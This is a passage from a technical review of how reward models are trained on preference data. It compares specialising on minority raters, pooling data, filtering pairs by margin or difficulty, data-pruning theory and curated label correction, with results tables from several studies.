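These experiments include no pooled reward model, so they can't show whether a minority is better off with its own model than with one trained on everyone's preferences. They also score chatbots rather than reward models, and a reward model's accuracy can predict poorly how well its chatbot performs. Raj cites a benchmark of personal preferences on which the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08 to 0.31.

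### Training on everyone, then on the minority, then on both

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured what a reward model gains and loses when it specialises in a minority. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on everyone's preference pairs, continued training it on the minority's pairs alone, and then combined the two models into one. The model also received a learned vector for each user and examples of answers that user had liked.

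All the users were simulated. In the Personal-LLM data, each of 100 users judged answers by a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. The weights were so uneven that nearly every user in effect followed a single model. The minority was the 15 users who agreed least with the others, and they had 300 training pairs and 300 test pairs in total. In the DSP data, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles of answer. The academic style was preferred by 60% of users, the business style by 25%, and each of the three minority styles by 5%.

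The table gives accuracy in per cent. The overall figures for the third row are derived from the group sizes.

| Training | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, overall | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no user information | 56.67 | 87.88 | 83.20 | 31.47 | 78.76 | 71.67 |
| Everyone, with user information | 70.33 | 89.29 | 86.45 | 69.67 | 78.40 | 77.09 |
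| Then minority pairs only | 86.67 | 74.47 | 76.30 | 82.73 | 49.41 | 54.41 |
| Combined model (PAFO) | 75.00 | 91.06 | 88.65 | 74.47 | 78.72 | 78.08 |

Continued training on the minority's small set of pairs raised accuracy for the minority by 16 points in Personal-LLM and 13 in DSP. It lowered accuracy for the majority by 15 and 29 points respectively, so overall accuracy fell in both. This happened even though nobody had selected the pairs for disagreement with a model.

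On DSP, the specialised model did no better than guessing on the majority's pairs, but it had not fully reversed the majority's preferences. Each DSP pair compares the user's favourite style with one of the other four, chosen at random, so a model that always ranked the three minority styles above the two majority ones would get only 12.5% of the majority's pairs right. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the forgetting that often follows further training on narrow data.

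The DSP results also show that a pooled model can perform badly for a minority. Without user information, it ranked 31.47% of the minority's pairs correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always preferred the academic style, then the business style, and guessed among the rest would score 25%. Adding user information raised the minority's accuracy by 38 points, far more than any later step, and barely lowered the majority's accuracy. Two other personalised methods stayed below 34% for the minority, so the gain depended on how the user information was added.

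To build the combined model, Zhao and colleagues started from a minority specialist and trained it on everyone's pairs again. For each pair, a teacher supplied a target probability. The teacher was the minority specialist if the user belonged to a minority, and the model trained on everyone otherwise. The loss was

α × (Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) × (cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities)

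The cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probability equals the teacher's. In one example, a simulated user with literary tastes preferred a rhymed answer about job hunting to a businesslike one. The model trained on everyone gave the rhymed answer a margin of −3.77, or a 2% chance of being preferred. The combined model gave it a margin of 0.66, or a 66% chance.

Zhao and colleagues' combined model improved on the model trained on everyone for both groups, but it kept less than a third of the specialist's gain for the minority in Personal-LLM and just over a third in DSP. Its advantage over simpler methods was also small. Giving minority pairs up to 1.3 times the usual weight, with no specialist or teacher, achieved 73.33% minority accuracy in Personal-LLM, with five fewer test pairs correct than the combined model. In DSP, this reweighting reached 72.73% for the minority but lowered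 majority accuracy by two points.

Dong and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they trained reward models for individual users. A model trained on all users' pooled data missed the preferences of users with minority views, while separate models preserved them. A shared model with user information was the most accurate on average but preserved those preferences only in part.

### Whose labels are in the training and test sets

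Separate models show much smaller benefits in studies with human raters than in studies with simulated users, who never contradict themselves and whose tastes researchers can make as different as they like. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed people two similar online comments that mentioned different social groups and asked whether a moderator should treat the comments alike. They trained classifiers on the answers from one demographic group at a time and tested them on every group. The classifiers are not reward models, but the same question arises of whether to train on each group separately or pool the data.

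The next table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible answers so that guessing scores 50%. Most of the 95% margins of error are between one and two points.

| Group in the test set | Trained on the same group | Trained on another group | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Men | 59.8 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| Non-White | 55.6 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
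| White | 66.5 | 58.1 | 64.5 |
| Under 38 | 60.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| 38 and over | 59.1 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| Democrats | 57.7 | 57.5 and 58.0 | 58.6 |
| Independents | 62.2 | 63.9 and 63.8 | 66.9 |
| Republicans | 58.9 | 58.8 and 58.1 | 60.3 |

For seven of the nine groups, the pooled classifier predicted the group's labels better than the group's own classifier did. A separate classifier was clearly better only for White raters.

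Test accuracy often depended more on which group labeled the test set than on which group labeled the training set. In the political comparison, every classifier scored highest on independents' labels, by about four to eight points, while switching the party that supplied the training labels changed accuracy by less than two points. The pattern was similar but weaker for gender. For race and age, the training group mattered about as much as the test group or more. Differences in test accuracy may mean that some groups' labels are more consistent, so a model can score higher on one group without representing that group any better.

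Two features of the study made separate training less likely to help. People labeled the data by guessing what the average American would say instead of giving their own opinions, so all the groups were trying to describe the same thing. Lerner and colleagues also adjusted each classifier's decision threshold to the group in the test set, which let a classifier trained on one group adapt to another group's overall tendency to say yes or no.

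A majority vote among the separate classifiers, which gave each demographic category equal weight, beat the pooled classifier by a statistically significant margin for eight of the nine groups, including large ones. But combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their training data. A vote among classifiers trained on random subsets would have shown how much of the gain came from giving the groups equal weight.

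In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Unlike Lerner and colleagues, they controlled for dataset size, training seven language models directly on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', by 0.049, and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046.

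The choice of raters has some effect even when training sets are the same size, which qualifies the finding that test labels matter more. But the effect was modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. People within each group also agreed only weakly about toxicity, with a reliability coefficient between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another language model scored the results, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on one group's ratings predicts that group's judgements better than a pooled model does.

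### When a group's own model predicts it better

The studies by Zhao and Lerner give opposite answers mainly because their groups disagreed to such different degrees. Zhao's simulated minorities had strong, consistent tastes that the majority rejected, and a few hundred to about 1,500 pairs were enough for specialisation to help. Lerner's raters differed only slightly in their labels, so the extra data in the pooled set usually helped more than a closer match to the group.

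The results also depend on the starting model. Zhao's specialists had already trained on everyone's pairs, so they only had to learn from the minority's labels where the minority differed. A model trained only on a small group's labels needs many more of them. A strong starting model may also improve less. In the country study, training on all of a country's pairs improved Tülu 3 much less than it improved the weaker OpenAssistant model.

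A group's share of the data and its number of labels have separate effects, though Mukherjee and colleagues varied them together. The share determines how much the group influences a pooled model, while the number determines how accurate the group's own model can be. A group that supplies 1% of a million labels has almost no influence on a pooled model, but its 10,000 labels are probably enough for a specialised model to predict its preferences better if they are distinctive. A group that supplies 30% of 500 labels has only 150, so the pooled model will probably predict its preferences better unless its members disagree sharply with everyone else.

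## Filtering by the strength or difficulty of a preference

Developers can also choose preference pairs without considering who rated them. A common method is to score both answers with a reward model and keep or drop the pair based on its margin, which is the score of the answer the rater preferred minus the score of the other. Some developers keep pairs with large margins because those labels are the most likely to be right. Others keep pairs with small margins because a model learns little from choices it can already predict. The country study kept pairs with negative margins, where the answer the rater rejected scored higher. All three filters can leave a small, lopsided training set, but they fail in different ways.

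| Pairs kept | Labels compared with the ranking most raters share | Usual result when the filter is too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear agreements (large positive margins) | nearly all match | crude cues and overconfidence, with accuracy well above 50% |
| Near ties (margins around zero) | about half match | accuracy near 50% |
| Disagreements (negative margins) | most contradict it | accuracy below 50% |

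The sign of the margin matters because a filter that uses only the margin's size keeps strong disagreements along with clear agreements. A filter that keeps the lowest signed margins selects disagreements first.

### Training on one band of strength at a time

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured the strength of preferences in Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. Ten reward models were trained on the same pairs in different orders, and a pair's strength was the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models. The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which a refusal to reveal a singer's home address was preferred to an answer that gave one, and 0.003 for a pair of nearly identical questions about a running routine. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, even though all ten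 models had trained on them.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups of about 15,000, and trained a new reward model on each. The two weakest groups, where every average was negative, produced models that did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Models from the next two groups were about 50% accurate. The other six groups produced good models, but the best one did not come from the strongest group.

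The result for the weakest fifth closely resembles the collapse of the country models. All the groups were the same size, so a shortage of pairs can't explain why only the two weakest fell below chance. Forgetting can't explain it either, because the new models had no earlier ranking to lose. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in these two groups and trained again, accuracy improved.

Wang and colleagues regard most of these labels as mistakes. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 weakest held-out pairs, compared with 54.4% for pairs near zero and 95.6% for the 500 strongest. But models trained on the original labels predicted the original held-out labels better than models trained on corrected ones did. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to noise, yet random errors in the training set can't help a model predict separate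 held-out labels. Some of the supposedly wrong labels probably reflect a consistent taste that GPT-4 doesn't share. The same uncertainty applies to the disagreements in the country study.

The model trained on the strongest tenth of pairs failed because it overfit in the strict sense, with training loss quickly falling towards zero while loss on held-out pairs rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model picked up surface patterns. A pair like the one about the singer's address shows how that could happen, since a model can rank it just by spotting the refusal. Label smoothing improved the result considerably. This fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models tend to memorise strong preferences.

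### An argument for keeping clear preferences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a mathematical reason to prefer strong pairs. Let p be the chance that a rater would prefer the labelled answer, and q the chance that the reward model gives it. If many people rated the pair, its loss would be

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

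Most data sets have only one label per pair, so developers use −ln q instead. The difference between the two is

(1 − p) × ln(q / (1 − q)) = (1 − p) × m

where m is the model's margin. For a margin of 1, the error is 0.05 if 95% of people would agree with the label and 0.45 if only 55% would. Repeated ratings would remove the error, but for an evenly split pair it takes about 97 of them to estimate p to within ten points with 95% confidence. Lin and colleagues then average the squared error over the whole data set:

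mean squared error = [variance of p + (1 − mean of p)²] × mean of m²

The first factor shrinks when people's preferences are strong on average and similar in strength from pair to pair, which is what "high and consistent" means in the paper's title.

The last step holds only if p and m are unrelated, but Lin and colleagues then estimate p from m with the logistic curve. If p follows that curve, a pair's error is zero for a tie, peaks at 0.28 at a margin of about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a margin of 3. Dropping near ties would therefore remove the pairs with almost no error. They also treat the label as always marking the more popular answer. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, they sometimes mark the other one, and the errors cancel out over many pairs. Support for the filter therefore has to come from the experiments.

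The filter ranks pairs by their absolute margin under a reward model trained on the full data set. Lin and colleagues kept the top 40% to 90% of the training pairs from the same Anthropic data and compared each subset with a random one of equal size. They trained chatbots against the resulting reward models and asked GPT-4 to compare 512 of the chatbots' answers with the answers raters had preferred. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each chatbot won, with the percentage of pairs kept in brackets.

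| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |

Choosing the best of six retention rates inflates the results for both filtered and random subsets, but the filter also beat random selection at nearly every rate. Lin and colleagues put the best rate at 50% to 60%, although the smallest model did best at 40%. They suggest that stricter filtering leaves data that oversimplifies what people prefer.

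The filter did not make the reward models more accurate. For Llama 2, filtered and random subsets gave about the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Filtering did raise "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, but this measure can rise just because the model becomes more confident. Suppose a model ranks seven pairs in ten correctly, with a margin of 1 on those pairs and −1 on the rest. Its calibrated accuracy is 59%. Tripling all its scores raises that to 68% without changing any ranking, and the average loss goes up from 0.61 to 0.95. The chatbots did improve, so wider margins may help in reinforcement learning.

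Even so, stable accuracy is much better than what the country models achieved at a similar retention rate. At 40%, Lin and colleagues still had about 48,000 pairs, most presumably labelled in line with the common ranking. When they kept the pairs with the smallest differences instead, accuracy dropped below 50%. We would expect higher accuracy from near ties, but GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half of the labels in the lowest fifth, so those labels may be wrong more often than right.

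Both of these studies infer preference strength from a model's scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead keeps all the pairs and infers strength from other signals, which it compares only within similar groups, such as one rater's choices. PRISM's slider scores would allow something similar for the country models, since a filter could drop pairs where the rater had only a weak preference, regardless of how the general model scored them.

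### Hard pairs in direct preference optimisation

Much of the research on difficult pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO trains the chatbot itself on preference pairs. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but an answer's score is how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it since training began:

score = β × ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

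Here π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and β is a setting. All scores start at zero, so DPO has no earlier ranking of this kind to reverse. Unlike reward-model training, DPO can also make the chatbot less likely to write the preferred answer, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 5, the loss decreases, but the chatbot is only 14% as likely to write the preferred answer as before. Researchers usually judge the result by the quality of the chatbot's answers rather than its accuracy on pairs.

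Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learns it. They defined a held-out pair's "learned step" as the training step after which its margin stays above 0.4. Models learned pairs in much the same order across 40 runs with four language models and different training subsets. Tracking every step takes a lot of compute, so for their filter they trained models on one half of the data, recorded the loss on the other half, and averaged over three random splits. This loss and the learned step had rank correlations of about 0.93.

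A loss above ln 2, or 0.69, means that the model scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. Removing the pairs with the highest loss therefore starts with those that the model ranks differently from the label, which is nearly the opposite of the country study's filter. The next table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts on which each chatbot beat GPT-4 Turbo. The adjusted figures correct for the judge's bias towards long answers.

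| Training | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, adjusted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| DPO without the hardest half | 28.9 | 27.1 | 25.3 | 24.9 |

The gains are large, but smaller after the adjustment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

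Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs are mostly correct but beyond the model's ability. Their main evidence against labelling errors is that flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. This test is weak because, if half of those labels were wrong, flipping all of them would correct one half and spoil the other. Wang and colleagues did see a benefit when they flipped only the fifth of pairs with the weakest preferences. Gao and colleagues also found that hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, a data set with known labelling errors, than in a smaller and cleaner one.

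Gao and colleagues tested the role of model ability by training Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard and fitted a curve to the results to find the best place to stop. The best share was the easiest 64% of pairs for the model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for the one with 14 billion, so the larger model could make use of harder pairs. Another possible reason for the difference is that larger models contradict fewer of the labels, which would leave fewer harmful pairs to remove. Gao and colleagues caution that they tested their principle only for DPO, so these percentages can't serve as cut-offs for reward models.

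The harm from hard pairs also depends on the training method. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty by the gap between the ratings AI judges gave the two answers, so its hard pairs are near ties rather than disagreements. Pang and colleagues ran DPO separately on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty bands, and it did worse as the rating gap narrowed. But when they ran DPO on the other pairs and then used the 7,387 closest pairs only to train the chatbot to imitate the preferred answers, its answers improved. The preferred answers in these pairs were evidently useful for training, even though the comparisons weren't. This method can't be applied directly to a reward model, which doesn't write answers, but Yang and colleagues added a similar text loss to reward model training.

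Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite filter in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They scored pairs with a chatbot already trained with DPO and kept the 10% with the lowest margins. Training on these pairs beat training on all of them in more than 67.5% of comparisons, which covered both reward models and DPO. To justify the choice, they argue that pairs with margins near zero produce large gradients, though pairs with negative margins produce even larger ones and come first in their ranking.

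This filter's success is surprising, given how badly the weakest tenth did for Wang and colleagues. The source of the margins may explain the difference. Wang's scoring models had trained on the same data, so a negative margin meant that a label conflicted with the rest of the set. Qi's scoring model came from elsewhere, and three of the four data sets were synthetic, so a negative margin may often have meant that the scoring model was wrong. Qi and colleagues also usually trained a different model from the one that supplied the scores, whereas each country model started as a copy of the model it had to contradict. Training separately on the pairs with negative margins and those with small positive margins in Qi's selection would test this explanation.

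### Easy examples for scarce data, hard ones for plentiful data

A theory of data pruning (the removal of training examples) suggests that both recommendations can be right. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the sum. A reward model with a frozen hidden representation works the same way. Its inputs are the differences between the two answers' representations, and the sign of the sum shows which answer scores higher. Examples are harder the closer they lie to the true boundary between the classes.

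Suppose points lie on a circle and the true rule labels every point in the right half as positive. A learner has to find the middle of that half from just one positive example, and guesses that the middle is where the example is. An easy example, 6° from the true middle, gives a rule that is wrong on about 3% of new points (6 out of 180 degrees), while a hard example, 84° from the middle and close to the boundary, gives one that is wrong on about 47%.

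With plenty of data the advantage reverses, and hard examples become more useful than easy ones because they locate the boundary more precisely. A thousand positive examples within 45° of the centre are consistent with any direction up to 45° off, so a classifier that fits them all can still have an error rate of up to 25%. Two hard examples, 84° from the centre on either side, rule out every direction more than 6° off. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained an image classifier on subsets of different sizes.

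With more inputs, the learner needs hard examples on every side. Dohmatob (2026) proves in *Hard Way, The Only Way* that when examples far outnumber the inputs N, the best choice is to keep only the 2N hardest. For a hidden representation with 768 entries, like GPT-2's, that would be 1,536 pairs, about twice as many as in an average filtered country set. The proof is for a squared loss, which uses the full data set inefficiently. The Bradley–Terry loss has a different shape and may gain less from this filtering. When data are scarce, Dohmatob finds it best to keep some share of the easiest examples if the scoring model is well aligned with the true rule, and all the data if it isn't.

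Sorscher and colleagues also calculated how much an inaccurate scoring model limits filtering. If the model's boundary is off by 10°, keeping less than 24% of a large data set brings no further benefit, and at 20° the limit is 46%. The OpenAssistant model ranked 58.55% of the country pairs correctly, which would mean its boundary was off by 75° if every label were right. Noisy labels account for some of this apparent error, but the model was clearly poor at identifying which pairs lay near the boundary.

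Label noise is a bigger problem for preference data than in Sorscher's analysis, where even the hardest examples have correct labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with a true margin of 0.2 gets the "right" label only 55% of the time, so the labels in a small set of near ties are largely random. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the theory to labels generated by a slightly wrong rule. Keeping hard examples was best only when both the labels and the scoring model were excellent. With poor labels and an excellent scoring model, it was better to keep easy ones. They also ran simulations comparing keeping hard examples with random selection, for large and small data sets and for good and poor labels. Using all the data was best in three of the four cases.

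The rule about scarce data doesn't carry over directly to pretrained models. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and found that the hardest 10% of the pictures worked as well as the full set, or better. Pretraining already covers much of what easy examples would teach a new model, so we can't judge whether data are scarce from the number of examples alone. But most of those pictures had correct labels. The theory also assumes that every model starts from scratch, so it can't predict the main risk in the country study, which is that training on a selected subset could reverse or erase a ranking the model had already learned.

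*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that filters that score each example are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less. On a much larger image collection, Sorscher and colleagues found that every score they tried made class sizes more unequal, which lowered accuracy until they rebalanced the classes. Preference filters can make topics unequal in the same way, and Lin and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the proportions of helpful and harmless pairs.

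### When training needs some easy examples

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) separated two kinds of difficulty that can be confused when using a single score. They recorded the probability that a language model gave to the correct label after each epoch. "Hard-to-learn" examples had a low average probability, and "ambiguous" ones had a probability that varied widely across epochs. They then trained new models on a third of WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model chooses between two words to fill a gap. The table gives accuracy in per cent on WinoGrande and on a similar test from another source.

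| Training examples | WinoGrande | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest average probability | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Difficult examples were clearly more useful than easy ones at this size. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the ambiguous set to 17% of the data, or about 6,800 examples, the model did no better than chance, however often they restarted training. Training still worked on random subsets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones was enough for training to succeed, and the model then scored higher on WinoGrande than one trained on the random subset. Accuracy fell again when they included too many easy examples.

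The hard-to-learn examples also contained many errors. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. Among the WinoGrande examples that a simple detector flagged for low average probability, 67% were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the others. Each WinoGrande sentence has a correct answer, so low probability is better evidence of a mistake there than in preference data.

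In the country study's threshold sweep, adding mild agreements to the disagreements also raised overall accuracy, but it eased a different problem. The strictly filtered country models had learned the wrong rule and fell below chance, whereas Swayamdipta's models stayed at chance because they had learned nothing from the ambiguous examples.

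## Small curated sets that generalise well

Reward models trained on a fraction of the available pairs sometimes do better on broad tests than models trained on all of them. In the successful cases, most labels match what people in general would choose, and the answers vary enough to cover what the model will later have to judge. After the country study's filtering, most labels no longer matched what people in general would choose, and the remaining answers may have covered less of what the model would later have to judge.

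### Correcting labels towards a reference model

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained reward models on the 26 million that remained after curation. Their intermediate experiments show that far fewer pairs can also be effective if they are well labelled.

The first stage of curation involved people and ran for eight rounds. Annotators checked pairs under detailed guidelines, with search engines and language models to help them, and their labels formed a "gold" set. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those it had ranked wrongly or with little confidence. The number of similar pairs, k, depended on the probability p that the reward model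 gave to the human choice:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Language models then relabelled the new pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already labelled.

Like the country study's filter, this search concentrates on the model's mistakes. But it also adds pairs where the model is already right, with up to four similar pairs for a gold pair with p = 0.55 and one for a gold pair with p = 0.95. It also keeps the earlier pairs when it adds new ones.

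The second stage used no human annotators, only language models, the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified. One check kept every pair whose label had a probability above 0.5 under the best first-stage model, and sent the others to language models to relabel. A stricter check kept a pair only if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best first-stage model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labels. In an experimental version, Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and trained on those.

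The first check applies the same threshold to the same quantity as the country study's filter, but keeps the pairs that the filter discards. The check treats disagreement with the reference model as a sign of a bad label, whereas the country study treated it as a sign of national taste.

Liu and colleagues tested the checks' accuracy by asking people to judge a random sample of kept and reversed pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which people agreed with the resulting label.

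| Reward models used for the check | Kept pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models | 71 | 60 |
| Best first-stage model | 78 | 79 |
| Gold model | 84 | 88 |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86 | 92 |

If a filter reverses 100 labels and people agree with 92 of the changes, it has corrected 92 labels and introduced eight errors. The two older models would have corrected 60 and introduced 40 errors. Reversing labels therefore only makes sense with a good reference model, and the OpenAssistant model from the country study would probably have been a poor one. The gold model's figures may be somewhat too high if the people who checked the sample followed the same guidelines as the people who labelled its training data.

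### More pairs or better labels

Experiments on an earlier version of the data set, with 16 million pairs, separated the effect of size from that of curation. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set barely improved the reward model. The next table shows average scores on public benchmarks as data accumulated over the eight rounds of the first stage. "Reversed" means the training set also included rejected pairs with their labels swapped.

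| Round | Uncurated | Curated with human guidance | Same, plus reversed pairs | Curated by models only | Same, plus reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

After eight rounds, the curated set gave a score 6.8 points higher than the uncurated data it came from, despite containing fewer pairs. Putting the rejected pairs back with reversed labels added another four points. The resulting set contains nearly the same prompts and answers as the uncurated one, so most of the 10.8-point difference between them must come from the labels.

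Reversal helped only when people had guided the curation. When models curated alone, it lowered the score in most rounds. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of their hardest pairs without human guidance and also saw no benefit.

The human annotation also had to be careful. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had written criteria for each pair and could use outside tools, they raised it to 74.2.

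In the final training run on the 16 million pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters overtook the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion, after only 290,000 pairs (1.8%). Those pairs were the first part of a run on the whole curated mixture, so they presumably sampled all its subjects and sources. A filter that picks out one unusual 1.8% would give a very different set. Also, 290,000 pairs is still nearly 400 times as many as an average country had left after filtering.

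### Comparing whole data sets and equal-sized subsets

The finding that part of a data set can be enough goes back at least to Shen, Sharma and Qin's *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024). They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large samples from four public data sets. On RewardBench, 10,000 pairs or a tenth of a data set was often enough, and more pairs sometimes lowered the scores. A model trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety data set, beat one trained on 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

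More data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. The gain was largest on SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4% to 4.7% each time the training set doubled. At that rate, cutting the set to a tenth would lower accuracy by roughly 8% to 15%. So a small sample was enough for the broad benchmark but not for learning the data set's own preferences. Training on more pairs from one source can specialise a reward model, much as filtering can, though here it harmed general performance far less.

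Liu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a larger comparison. They trained one reward model on each of about 40 public data sets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data scored 68.9 on average, and the best model trained on a single set scored 69.4. Models trained on a set of 80,000 pairs and a set of 700,000 scored similarly, at 68.9 and 68.7. These differences are too small to rank the data sets, because models trained on three closely matched subsets in another of their experiments differed by up to 0.6 points.

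A model trained on Anthropic's comparisons about harmlessness did far worse than models trained on the other data sets, scoring 44.8 on average. It matched users' preferences on only 41.9% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. No filter had selected the training comparisons for disagreement with a model. A plausible reason for the low scores is that raters rewarded caution when users made harmful requests, and the reward model then favoured cautious answers to ordinary requests as well. Training on a narrow subject can thus produce accuracy below chance elsewhere, even if every label is right for that subject.

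Comparisons between data sets can't isolate a filter's effect, because the sets also differ in prompts, answers and raters. Comparing equal-sized subsets of the same data, as the country study did with its random control, works better. Shen and colleagues compared random subsets with pairs whose two answers differed clearly in content, which they expected to carry more information. The selected pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

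*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports a similar test of a quality filter. Its developers were training an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge answers and explain its verdicts. They suspected that four of their largest data sets were of uneven quality, so they scored the data with an existing reward model and dropped everything below a threshold. For each set, they compared a filtered subset with a random one of the same size (for example, 20,000 data points each). Filtering helped considerably with some data sets and less with others, and the developers used these results to decide where to filter and how strictly. This variation shows why a filter that works on one data set needs to be compared with random selection again on the next. The size of the benefit may not carry over to reward models, because the trained model writes its judgements instead of giving scores.

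### What a filter does to the labels

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, provide a precise way to describe what the successful filters preserve. For a given prompt, they define the preference contained in a data set as the share of comparisons between two answers that each one wins:

ω(A over B) = (wins of A over B) / (wins of A over B + wins of B over A)

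They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss moves the model's probabilities as close as possible to these shares for the pairs in the data. A filter can change the shares, which pairs are included, or both.

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, 70 of them prefer A, and the general reward model also scores A higher. The table shows what would be left after different kinds of filtering.

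| Filter | Labels for A | Labels for B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Random half | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Keep disagreements with the general model | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Keep agreements with the general model | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| Keep agreements and reverse the rest | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A random filter leaves the share of labels favouring A at about 70%, as does any filter that selects pairs by their prompts or answer text and ignores which answer won. The disagreement filter leaves only labels favouring B, even though 70% originally favoured A. A model that fits the remaining labels perfectly will then predict the wrong preference for most people.

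Filters like those of Liu and colleagues also distort the share, but in the other direction. Models trained on the filtered data will rank A above B, as most people do, and overstate how much people agree. This doesn't hurt pairwise accuracy on common preferences. The filtering removes noise from careless labels, along with the labels of all 30 people who preferred B, whether they were careless or had good reasons.

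Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may not capture minority preferences. Their annotators prioritised questions with objective answers and little controversy, and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better. About three quarters of the pairs in the collection were objective by the language models' estimate. Many of the benchmarks also test objective correctness, which suits this kind of curation. But the improvement extends to ordinary users' tastes, as their main 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 77.3% of the votes from Chatbot Arena, compared with 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

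The same method would be a poor way to build a reward model for Chile or Israel. If a country's preferences differ from the reference model's, the checks would discard or reverse the labels that express those differences. The good results are therefore evidence that reward models can learn widely shared preferences from curated data, but they don't show how to learn a minority's preferences from a small set.

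### Coverage and connectivity

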